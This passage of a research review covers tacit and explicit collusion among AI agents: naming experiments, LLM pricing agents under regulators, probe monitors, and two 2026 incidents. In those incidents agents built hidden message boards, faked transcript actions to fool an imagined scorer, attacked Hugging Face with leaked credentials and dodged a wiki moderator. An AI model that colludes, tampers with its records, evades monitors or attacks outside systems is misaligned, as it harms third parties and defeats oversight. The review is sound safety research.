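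Outside the laboratory, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) similarly found that simple models of copying reproduce how agents on a public wiki spread across its pages and built their names (*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*). Precedent strengthens silent coordination because a copy can learn a practice without discussing it with anyone. It also makes the coordination easier to catch, because the copy learns the practice from notes in plain English that a monitor of the wiki could also read.

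Telling Gemma about "copies of you" rather than "other instances of the same agent" raised its collusion by 18 points in groups of four, but by less than 5 points in groups of 16 or more. The change in wording made copies more willing to post but did not change where they met. On average, models did not respond more strongly to notes in their own model's style.

### What the rule did

Tan and colleagues also tested 14 models, in groups of 16 copies each, with and without the rule against sharing. The rule lowered collusion in eight models, by between 7 and 55 points. It made no clear difference in four, two of which hardly colluded anyway. In Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120B, collusion was higher with the rule, by 11 and 4.5 points. Mentioning the forbidden behavior may have made it more likely in these two models, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

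Claude Opus 4.6 responded most clearly to the rule, and its copies never colluded when it was in place. Without the rule, they settled on the same page title, posted every answer in their notes and took 55% of their chances to collude, so they were obviously able to coordinate without talking. In pairs, banning only the sharing of answers also reduced Opus's collusion to zero, while banning only the use of shared answers left it at 5%.

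With the rule, copies of Qwen3-8B posted nearly as often as without it, but holders and seekers chose the same title about half as often. Collusion fell from 78% to 62%. A rule can therefore weaken a focal point without making the copies more obedient, just as a price ceiling can create one.

Tan and colleagues ranked the 14 models by score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that more capable models did not collude more. Without the rule, there was no clear trend. With the rule, collusion fell as scores rose, but this trend depended on the four Claude models. Even two of the highest scorers differed widely without the rule, with Opus 4.6 colluding in 55% of chances and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 0.1%. The large groups contained only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the effect of precedent on the strongest models is unknown.

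### Would they do it anyway?

The wiki quiz had a rule about what the copies weren't allowed to do, but the copies were never told in any condition that anybody would check. The researchers varied the rule, the size of the group, what the copies knew about each other and what was already on the wiki. The instructions always described the wiki as open to anonymous edits, which gave the copies little reason to expect monitoring. There was also no penalty for collusion, and no training that could have taught the copies to hide it.

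The quiz also gave the copies no open channel, so they had to guess page titles to meet, and their silence can't have been a response to monitoring. The Qwen models ran with their reasoning switched off, so there was no chain of thought to monitor. These experiments therefore can't show that monitoring pushes coordination into unspoken expectations, though they do show that a rule can suppress coordination but may also fail to.

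These results better support the view that copies would coordinate whether or not anyone reads what they write than the view that monitoring makes them do so. With no monitor and no reason to match, copies of one model named the same thing 58% of the time. Monitoring is therefore a poor first explanation if a developer finds two monitored copies exploiting the same loophole.

To collude in the quiz, copies had to choose the same title, a holder had to post the answer, and a seeker had to use it. Opus's copies could choose the same title but still followed the rule, so similarity lets copies coordinate without making them do so. A monitor might make holders less likely to post without changing which titles copies choose.

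In the earlier model of talking and silence, agents that lost 5 from a mismatch would try to coordinate silently only if their chance of matching was above 33%. If agents had to match on page titles, two Gemma copies, with a 64% chance, would still try when a monitor made talking too risky. Two Qwen copies, at 30%, would be just below the threshold and give up, as would a mixed pair, which was far below it at 5%. In the quiz itself, a seeker that opened an empty page lost nothing and could still guess, so even poorly matched copies had a reason to try.

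A fairly small change to the quiz would test the effect of monitoring. Half of the groups could have a message channel as well as the wiki, and half of each set could read in their instructions that a reviewer checks every message. If copies coordinate regardless of monitoring, those with a channel should use the wiki equally often with and without the reviewer. If monitoring displaces coordination, those told about the reviewer should move from the channel to the wiki. If monitoring suppresses coordination, they should stop sending messages and use the wiki no more than those without a reviewer.

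## Pricing agents under a regulator

The existing experiments closest to that test use AI agents that set prices. In most of them, the agents cannot send each other messages, so any coordination is tacit. Researchers can measure this coordination in money, and some also varied whether a regulator was watching.

### The game and its benchmarks

Most of these experiments use the same game. Two agents each sell a product that costs $1 to make. In every round they choose prices at the same time, then see both prices and their own sales and profit. A game usually lasts 300 rounds. The cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them, because the products differ slightly. Each product has a weight of e^((2 − *p*)/0.25), where *p* is its price, and buying nothing has a weight of 1. Demand of 100 units splits among these three options in proportion to their weights.

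If each agent chooses the best price for itself given the other's price, both end up at about $1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge about $1.93, the monopoly price. Some researchers score prices, and others profits, on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level). The two scores diverge when an agent charges more than the monopoly price, because its profit then falls as its price rises.

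At the monopoly price, each agent earns about $33.80 a round. If one cuts its price to $1.66 and the other doesn't react, the undercutter earns about $41.20. If the other also cuts its price, and both settle at the competitive price, each earns only $22.30 a round from then on. The high price is stable if each agent expects the other to react this way.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in this game. Older pricing algorithms had also learned to charge high prices, but often only after long training. GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any training for the game or instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how the wording of their instructions affected prices. Agents told not to "take actions which undermine profitability"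 charged more than agents reminded that lowering a price usually increases sales volume.

The first group also wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished games to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed worry about a price war, and let the agent choose again. It chose significantly higher prices, so the notes did influence what the agents did. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to catch collusion by reading agents' notes.

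### Logging, revision and veto

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, Anto and Vazquez put a regulator in the game. They tested three models under three kinds of oversight: passive logging of the agents' actions, a single request to revise, and a hard veto.

The veto lowered Claude Sonnet 4's price to the competitive level, and the request to revise lowered DeepSeek-Chat V3's price below it. GPT-5.4 mini's price stayed above that level under all three kinds of oversight. Anto and Vazquez relate these differences to how each model described the regulator's interventions in its notes. GPT-5.4 mini set its price just under the regulator's cap, much as American credit card issuers charged the highest rate the law allowed. DeepSeek treated the cap as a target and cut its price past it, and Claude described the regulated price as something it had discovered about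 the market.

Of the three interventions, only logging is strictly monitoring. A veto or a request to revise also gives the agent feedback, so a lower price afterwards doesn't show that being watched had any effect. Logging left GPT-5.4 mini above the competitive price, and the results that Anto and Vazquez highlight for the other two models came from the stronger interventions. Their abstract reports effects of −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision on an index of above-competitive pricing, but gives no separate figure for logging, which may have lowered prices a little or not at all.

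### Telling agents about the monitor

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of monitoring. The agents ran on a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter open Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Some were told in their instructions that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both, to make sure they weren't colluding, but nobody acted on what the agents did or wrote.

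The table gives average profits on the scale from competitive (0) to monopoly (1), over 20 games per condition.

| Instruction | No message | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| The same, with a suggestion to cooperate | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| The same, with an order to collude | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

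If monitoring the agents' thoughts had caused displacement, profits should have stayed high while their notes became less revealing. Under the plain instruction, profits did stay the same, but the notes were no less revealing. A second model read the notes and estimated the probability that the agent was colluding. Its estimates averaged 34% without the message and 35% with it.

In the second row, agents with a suggestion to cooperate earned almost twice as much of the available collusive profit when they were told that somebody was monitoring their thoughts, and their notes again looked no different. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance given the reported margins of error, even with nine comparisons in the table. But the same message made no difference under the plain instruction and slightly lowered profits under the order to collude, so the rise is weak evidence for a general effect.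 Warnings about monitored behaviour did better in the first row, though the margins of error there are wide enough to include no effect.

Garra tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model, with a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. Among agents told to protect profitability, the average price fell from $1.73 to $1.58, but six of the seven games still ended above the competitive price. Among agents given the reminder about lower prices, the average rose slightly, from $1.40 to $1.45. With seven games in each condition, this rise could easily be noise.

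The warning seems to have barely changed how often the agents wrote about price wars in their notes. Garra counted 1,610 sentences about price wars without the warning and 503 with it, but the first count seems to cover 42 games and the second only 14. That works out at about 38 sentences per game without the warning and 36 with it. Some agents given the warning also began to write about complying with antitrust law.

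Penalties that the agents didn't know about worked better. Garra reduced the profits of agents that kept their prices high, and took more the further their prices were above the competitive level and the longer they stayed there. The agents saw only their reduced profits. The average price among those protecting profitability fell to $1.51, and a search of the notes found no clear sign that any agent had noticed a regulator. Oversight can evidently change prices without the agents knowing about it, as long as it changes what they earn.

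Fines don't always have this effect. Riemer and colleagues used another copy of their small model to fine the sellers, and profits fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 with two sellers and rose from 0.15 to 0.31 with three. They report that *Institutional AI* (2026) achieved larger improvements in a game where firms choose quantities, although profits there also stayed above the competitive level.

### An order not to collude

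Riemer and colleagues also told their agents to avoid collusion, including the tacit kind. The average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. When the researchers added a description of cartels from Wikipedia, it reached $2.07, which is higher than a monopolist would charge. Profits on the scale fell to 0.19 with the instruction alone and to 0.01 with the description added. Because the sellers earned less at these higher prices, this looks more like poor pricing than successful collusion.

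GPT-5.4, a more capable model, charged an average of $1.55 under the plain instruction and $1.47, the competitive price, when told not to collude. The paper's general claim that collusion persists despite such instructions therefore holds for the small model but not for GPT-5.4.

### What the notes revealed

Anto and Vazquez compared three places where an agent might reveal its strategy: its private notes, its public justification, and a structured disclosure flag. Sometimes the public justification left out strategic content that was in the notes, which they call cosmetic compliance. In other cases the notes themselves did not make the strategy clear. The flag was the cleanest of the three across the models, but none of the three reliably showed how an agent had interpreted the rule. Anto and Vazquez attribute this to agents writing all three for their own purposes and not for an auditor.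 For example, an auditor who read about a "discovery" in Claude's notes might not realise that the regulator had caused it.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the reasoning and prices of nine models without varying oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive, with profits 98% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level in games with two sellers. It also wrote openly that it intended to cooperate. GPT-5 reached 56%, and its reasoning accurately described which prices and profits affected each other.

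Lee and Park conclude from this that reading the chain of thought cannot be the only safeguard. The claim in the paper's subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion is too strong, because Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from the reasoning alone. Their results are a problem for a monitor that looks for a mismatch between what an agent writes and what it does, since an agent that honestly describes a high-price strategy shows no mismatch.

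Riemer and colleagues separated the agents' text from their behaviour further. They found the moments in their games that led to the largest rises and the largest falls in later profits, and calculated the average difference between the model's activations in the two groups. They then added or subtracted this difference in new agents' activations while the agents were writing. Subtracting it lowered profits to 0.01, almost exactly the competitive level, and adding it raised them to 0.78. The second model's estimate that the agents were colluding stayed between 32% and 34% throughout.

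A panel of seven models did no better as judges. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the most competitive agents an average collusion score of 7.6 out of 10 and the most collusive ones 3.2. Behaviour can change a great deal without a reader noticing, but the researchers caused this change by editing activations. The result doesn't show that agents can separate their text from their prices by themselves. In some of the unedited notes, agents stated their strategy plainly, and one wrote that "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price".

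### Sellers who could send messages

The agents in these pricing games had no open communication channel to abandon. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studies a market that included one. Five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In most conditions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers.

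In some sessions, another model, the overseer, checked these messages for collusion. The sellers' instructions described the monitoring and included a warning that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. If the overseer gave the messages its highest collusion score, the sellers could write no more than five characters at a time from then on. Some sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they didn't maintain healthy profit margins.

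| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Messages | $90.52 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

Under oversight, the price fell from $90.52 to roughly the level that sellers reached without messages. The overseen sellers' private reasoning also showed less coordination. The prices suggest that oversight suppressed coordination, because a silent understanding should have kept the price near $90.52.

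Many sellers kept trying to communicate after the limit came into force. Some sent a single "~" or a downward arrow, apparently to suggest holding or lowering the price. One planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Their messages became shorter and vaguer, which is closer to coded than to tacit coordination. But Agrawal and colleagues combined message monitoring with a threat and a limit on length, so we can't tell which of these lowered the price.

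When the chief executive pressured the sellers, the overseer made almost no difference. The sellers may have coordinated in a way the overseer couldn't stop. Agrawal and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that each seller resisted low prices because it faced its own threat.

Other experiments have tested whether agents will look for partners at all while being observed. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some models held back or stayed passive in a channel that a monitor was reading, while others did not.

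### Coordination, habit or mistake

High prices alone don't prove that agents are coordinating. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that two agents with high prices are colluding only if each would respond to undercutting with price cuts that make the undercutting unprofitable. Earlier experiments mostly inferred such responses from correlations between one agent's price and the other's previous price.

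Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. In the GPT-4 games with the instruction to protect profitability, a $1 change in the rival's price was associated with a change of about 10 cents in the agent's own price one round later. Prices were also slow to change, so the response would build up to about 20 cents over time. Suppose one agent cuts its price from $1.93 to $1.66 and the other eventually cuts its own by 20% as much, or about 5 cents. The undercutter still earns about $39 a round, up from $33.80, so a response of this size would not deter it.

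An agent that chose its most profitable price in each round would match more of the rival's price cut, about 40%, without intending to punish the rival. A positive correlation therefore doesn't distinguish a cartel from ordinary competition. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the small changes in those games, but researchers would have to make such a cut to test this.

Fish and colleagues' experiment replacing agents' notes is more convincing because it shows that worry about a price war raises prices. But an agent can expect retaliation from a rival that would never retaliate. Two such agents might keep their prices high indefinitely without anyone enforcing a cartel. Each would still be acting on an expectation about the other, which is enough for tacit coordination in Schelling's sense.

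Another explanation is that copies of a model share a habit of charging high prices, just as copies in the naming games gave the same answer with no reason to match. Cao and Hu (2026) model this in *LLM Collusion* with two sellers who use the same pretrained model, which has a built-in pricing tendency. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level, while short-sighted ones priced competitively, and the results changed steadily with how much the agents valued future profits. A fixed habit would not depend on the value of future profits, although an instruction to be patient might simply suggest a higher price.

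The same study found that three patient agents priced 36% above the competitive level, four priced 11% above it and five priced 3% above it. Human sellers in laboratory experiments who couldn't communicate were also much worse at keeping prices high as their numbers grew. When a language model faced an older type of learning algorithm, prices stayed near the competitive level, which suggests that a language model needs a partner that responds to its signals to keep prices higher.

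*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) complicates both explanations. The same base model could price competitively in one set-up and well above the competitive level in another, so the weights alone don't determine the price. But giving agents less information about their rivals' prices didn't reliably make them price competitively. This counts somewhat against the idea that fear of punishment keeps prices up, since an agent can't easily punish a price cut it can't see, though it might notice its own lost sales.

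Some high prices are probably mistakes. Even without a competitor, the small model used by Riemer and colleagues earned only about 72% of the maximum profit. In their games with two sellers, the agents started near the competitive price and moved up, so the high price didn't carry over from the first round. They may have been coordinating or searching badly for a good price. The case for coordination is stronger where agents respond to the value of future profits than where researchers have measured only the final price.

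### Certifying pricing agents

Riemer and colleagues propose requiring companies to certify pricing agents before using them in real markets. A regulator would test each agent in simulated markets and judge it by its prices and profits, because neither its instructions nor its reasoning reliably shows what it will do. The tests would have to include copies of the agent as well as known collusive and competitive opponents. To pass, an agent would have to set sensible prices near the competitive level, so one that made little profit because it charged absurd prices would fail.

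The main legal objection is that this would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may usually match a rival's price if they haven't agreed to do so. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult and unstable. The petrol companies in Perth are an exception, but they needed years to establish a routine, while GPT-4 agents reached high prices within a single game.

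A certificate would apply only to a particular set-up, because one sentence in the instructions can change the price so much. Riemer and colleagues would tie it to a fixed prompt template and cancel it if the company added further instructions or retrained the model. Capable models might pass easily, because the approved prompt could include the single instruction that made GPT-5.4 competitive in their game. *How language model agents reshape price competition* also recommends that companies log the model version, prompt, memory, market data and any human changes to the recommended price. These logs would help a regulator check that the agent in use is the one that passed.

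The tests would also need to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. Even then, an agent might recognise when it is being tested and price competitively only then. Riemer and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 and suggest reading the agent's activations for signs that it has recognised the test.

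## OpenAI's agents and their message boards, 2026

In the pricing experiments, researchers decided whether the agents could talk. In two incidents in 2026, agents run by OpenAI had no approved way to contact each other and made their own. Both groups left long written records, and investigators could also read one group's private reasoning. These agents had a strong reason to cooperate in ways the rules forbade, and many expected their work to be read.

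### A wiki and a package store

The first incident took place mainly on DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors published the record in September 2026. According to the summary in noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, agents left about 18,000 messages on a handful of public wikis in May and June, under more than 3,700 names. OpenAI had meant to let the agents read the internet but not write on it. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions, mostly about US statistics. Many agents received the same series, so one that had reached the fourth question could help another still on the second.

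The second incident began in July with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken this way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from each other. About 1,200 of them found a message board inside an internal store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased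 research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, and Von Arx and her co-authors also think the two groups of agents were separate.

### How they found each other

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many tried the package store. The store didn't keep its users' activity separate, so the agents noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent realised it could leave messages in the names of folders it created there. It posted one line naming its task, describing the obstacle and asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

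Other agents had started a board elsewhere in the same store about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. An even older board had disappeared on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the store after an outage, erasing everything in it. The new agents began running the next evening with no memory of that board, and some were exchanging messages in the store within about 20 hours.

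These repeated discoveries look like what Tan and colleagues call default salience. Similar models with the same problem searched the same places and had the same idea when they got there. But most agents didn't have to guess exactly where the others would be. Once shared habits had led them to the store, they could see its list of folders and read the messages. The wiki's list of recent edits also made messages easy to find, and Tan and colleagues left that list out of their quiz.

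### Conventions within hours

By the end of the first evening, agents on the package store had settled on ways to name themselves, label questions and results, and address replies. They began every message with "zz", which put messages at the top because the tool they used to read the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

Some conventions needed a second try. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without seeing the first attempt, had the same idea and asked others to leave replies in its inbox. The practice spread slowly at first. A third inbox appeared about eight hours later, and within minutes another agent had looked at it and written in its reasoning that it would copy the convention. On 13 July, after cases of mistaken identity, agents started to sign important messages cryptographically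 so that others could check who had sent them.

Agents also relied on conventions to decide what to do when nobody answered. In one team, only one agent was allowed to update a shared file. The file vanished and that agent went quiet. In its reasoning, a teammate considered how long another agent had waited in a similar case, which is precedent in Lewis's sense. It then announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. Although the teammate took its rule from precedent, it still put its plan in writing. This approach worked less well when another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and took the silence as consent.

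De Marzo and colleagues could measure how conventions spread on the wiki because its records show what each agent could have seen before it wrote. Agents made up their own usernames, such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. Only 6% of the pieces in these names were new. If two in ten of the most recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too.

The same data roughly separate the effect of precedent from that of habit. Some agents called the fourth question "R4" and others "#4". Agents that came to a page where everyone had written "#4" wrote "R4" only 5% of the time. Habit had a stronger effect on capitalization, where models have their own tendencies whatever the wiki looks like. Agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. So precedent almost entirely determined how agents used terms coined on the wiki, but it had somewhat less influence where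 the model already had a preference.

### Why they needed words

A focal point helps agents match each other, but it can't give them information that only one of them has. If the next question on the wiki agents' test concerns one of the 50 US states, copies of a model might all guess the same state and be wrong, because the test determines which state comes next. An agent further along in the series could tell them. Many posts shared this kind of information, listing the states so far and asking anyone ahead to add the next.

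The attack on Hugging Face depended on the same kind of knowledge. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Other agents could not have worked out those credentials by thinking about what each other would expect. The next morning, the first agent found a weakness in one of Hugging Face's services. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours.

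The agents also divided up work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the task, and whose results only the others could use. To volunteer for such a job, an agent has to know which experiment the others need and where to send the result, which it can't work out by guessing.

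Of the messages and files that the investigators could classify, about half shared information or ideas, a quarter were questions or requests, and only about 5% proposed, claimed, assigned or halted work. The agents seem to have written far more to share information than to agree on who should do what.

Shared expectations reduced how much the agents had to write. They often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, including the founder's first request for help. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A person reading one of these messages on its own would have struggled to understand it, although no agent had tried to disguise it.

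Most agents also did not wait for orders. An AI classifier found that 25 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour did so at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. Others read what was happening and took on part of the work. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, but added "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. It was following an unspoken rule learned from precedent, though that precedent consisted of thousands of written messages.

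### The moderator's deletions

A volunteer moderator on the wiki noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and spent weeks deleting them. If this kind of pressure pushed agents to coordinate without words, they should have begun to rely on something other than posts.

The agents moved to other pages instead. On 19 June, one noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Agents then made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ, and one posted a notice about where to look if the current page vanished, according to a timeline by the software developer Willison. The moderator could read that notice too. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) also found 62 edits in which an agent recreated a deleted page.

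Murtuza reports that activity on a page dropped sharply after the moderator deleted it. This is weak evidence about total activity, because agents could write elsewhere, and they made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

But the moderator put very little pressure on the agents. Half of the deleted pages had been up for about fifteen days or more, while an agent typically worked for an hour or two. When the activity ended, only 292 of 4,024 pages had been deleted and not recreated. In the earlier model of talking and silence, agents have good reason to keep talking when a monitor has such a small chance of catching them in time. The agents' usernames also suggest that they weren't worried about being recognised. "Open", usually from "OpenAI", appeared in 432 of the 1,201 names that De Marzo and colleagues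 studied.

### An imaginary scorer

Within hours of founding their message board, the ExploitGym agents had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into the programs. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that another model would read each agent's transcript, the record of its run, and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

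This belief led some agents to avoid looking at the flag for their own task, and to warn newcomers not to look, so that it wouldn't appear in their transcripts too early. It also led at least 20% to show a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% managed to falsify some of the actions recorded there. The falsifications that the investigators found were small tests.

The agents kept communicating, although posting a message was an action and so went into the transcript they expected the scorer to read. That expectation gave them more to discuss. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the board's activity concerned projects to deceive the scorer or to replace the programs it would check. Many agents joined the attack itself because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

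The agents' private reasoning stayed frank as well. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all the transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the scorer, and it found no evidence of this. Agents wrote openly in their reasoning about faking the record of their actions, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that reasoning too.

This weakens the claim that agents stop putting their reasoning into words when they expect a reader. These agents had a motive, believed something would check their work, and could plan for that check, and they did so in words. How far the result extends depends on what they expected the reader to look at.

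The agents may have thought the scorer would ignore their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren’t necessarily logged? Yes transcript", which seems to distinguish its thoughts from the record of its actions. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure where such a belief came from. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the models may have learned that scorers don't react to it, or they may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper. Frank notes are weaker evidence if the agents thought nobody would grade them. GPT-6 Astra wrote less when OpenAI told it a monitor was reading its notes.

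The agents also expected the scorer to penalize them for obtaining a flag illegitimately, and they tried to keep that out of the transcript. They had less reason to think it would penalize conversation. If the scorer had failed every agent that contacted another, they might have sent fewer messages, or more disguised ones.

Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. In the clearest examples of hiding from people, agents wrote innocent-sounding descriptions of malicious changes to mislead the companies they were attacking. An agent that doesn't think about human investigators has no reason to say less because of them, so the incident can't show what agents would do if they did think about investigators.

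The agents' behaviour may also depend on their training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, which might explain why they took assignments from strangers so readily. Several researchers also said that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Models with different training, particularly those that developers had penalised for what they wrote, might behave differently, as the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment did.

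There was also no comparison group of the same agents, given the same impossible tasks but told that their transcripts would stay private. Those agents might have talked just as much, or more, so we can't rule out that the imaginary scorer suppressed some coordination.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and their remit excluded the earlier message boards in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed the report to include at most thirty raw excerpts of reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note it, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for the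 analysis.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

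The finding about reasoning rests on a search by the same model. A similar search for falsified actions missed several known cases, including one by the founder of the board. Manipulated reasoning could be harder to find than a falsified command, since a successful example would look like ordinary reasoning. The finding is good evidence that agents did not discuss such manipulation often and openly, but weaker evidence that none of them manipulated their reasoning.

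For the wiki, Von Arx and her co-authors had the public posts but no chains of thought, so they could not check what the agents expected the moderator or anyone else to do. The server also did not log which pages each agent read, so De Marzo and colleagues could reconstruct only what was visible to each agent.

People find incidents like these because the agents wrote things down. After the wiki report appeared, a researcher set an AI agent to search the web for the same odd usernames and phrases. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this is unconfirmed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. This kind of search can't find agents that cooperated without posting anything, so the known cases, like known cartel cases, overrepresent coordination that required communication.

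The ExploitGym data have the same bias. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the message board's address, so agents that never used the board are missing. If two such agents had cheated in the same way because each expected the other to, the investigators would not have seen it.

Other entries in the package store hint at how much similar behaviour went on without messages. The part of the store that held the board also contained about 18.8 million entries that did not begin with "zz". Wijk and colleagues, working with an OpenAI researcher, concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. But in a sample chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 90% were related to cheating on hacking tasks. Some probably came from agents that also used the board, but none shows that one agent was relying on another.

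## Looking for coordination outside the text

When two agents cheat in the same way without exchanging a message, reading their text may not be enough to tell whether they relied on each other. A monitor can also examine the agents' activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in a network's internal numbers. It can also compare what the agents do together with what independent agents would have done.

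### Probes for groups of agents

At Oxford, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested probes on simulated committees in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Four agents choose between two options, for example which of two patients should receive a liver. In half the runs, two of the agents have secret orders to push for the worse option, and they plan together in a private channel. All four then discuss the case for three rounds and vote. The other runs use the same cases and names without the secret orders.

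The researchers trained a probe to tell colluders from honest agents by their activations, and used it to score each agent. No one knows in advance which agents might be working together, so a monitor has to use data from the whole group. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3, 2.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.9 − 0.3 = 2.6. A third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

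The results use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. On committee cases from subject areas the probe was not trained on, the best methods scored 1.00 for all four models.

The probes also did well in a game of blackjack, where one agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to signal when its partner should bet more. Each pair invented its own code, such as complaining about the weather when the count was bad. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00, even though the probe had been trained only on committees. Of the monitors that read the conversation, a Qwen model caught only 1 of the 20 colluding games, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 20 but also flagged every honest game. Claude made no mistakes when given a description of the card counting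 and some examples, but people running a monitor in real use wouldn't usually know which scheme to describe.

Results were weaker in six other settings, including code review and stock recommendations. Averaged over the methods, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.87, depending on the model. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of honest groups, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups. If 10 groups in 10,000 colluded, this monitor would catch about four of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Collusion was even harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents instead of four, two of them colluding, the best score for one model in these settings fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

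All of these colluders had been told to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried a set-up from Shi, Zhang and Yang's *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), in which two agents review each other's work but a software fault stops them from sending enough of it to check. Some agents still approved the work in 229 of 480 rounds. An agent's justification or later reflection revealed collusive reasoning in only two of those rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than chance at spotting the 229 rounds, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues can't say whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

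Probes also need access to the activations. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A company whose agents deal with another company's agents usually won't have access to the other agents' activations.

### Hidden signals in an auction

Language models can also pass activations to each other directly, which is faster than writing and leaves nothing in the transcript. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for this kind of channel in simulated auctions where cartel members tried to keep bids low.

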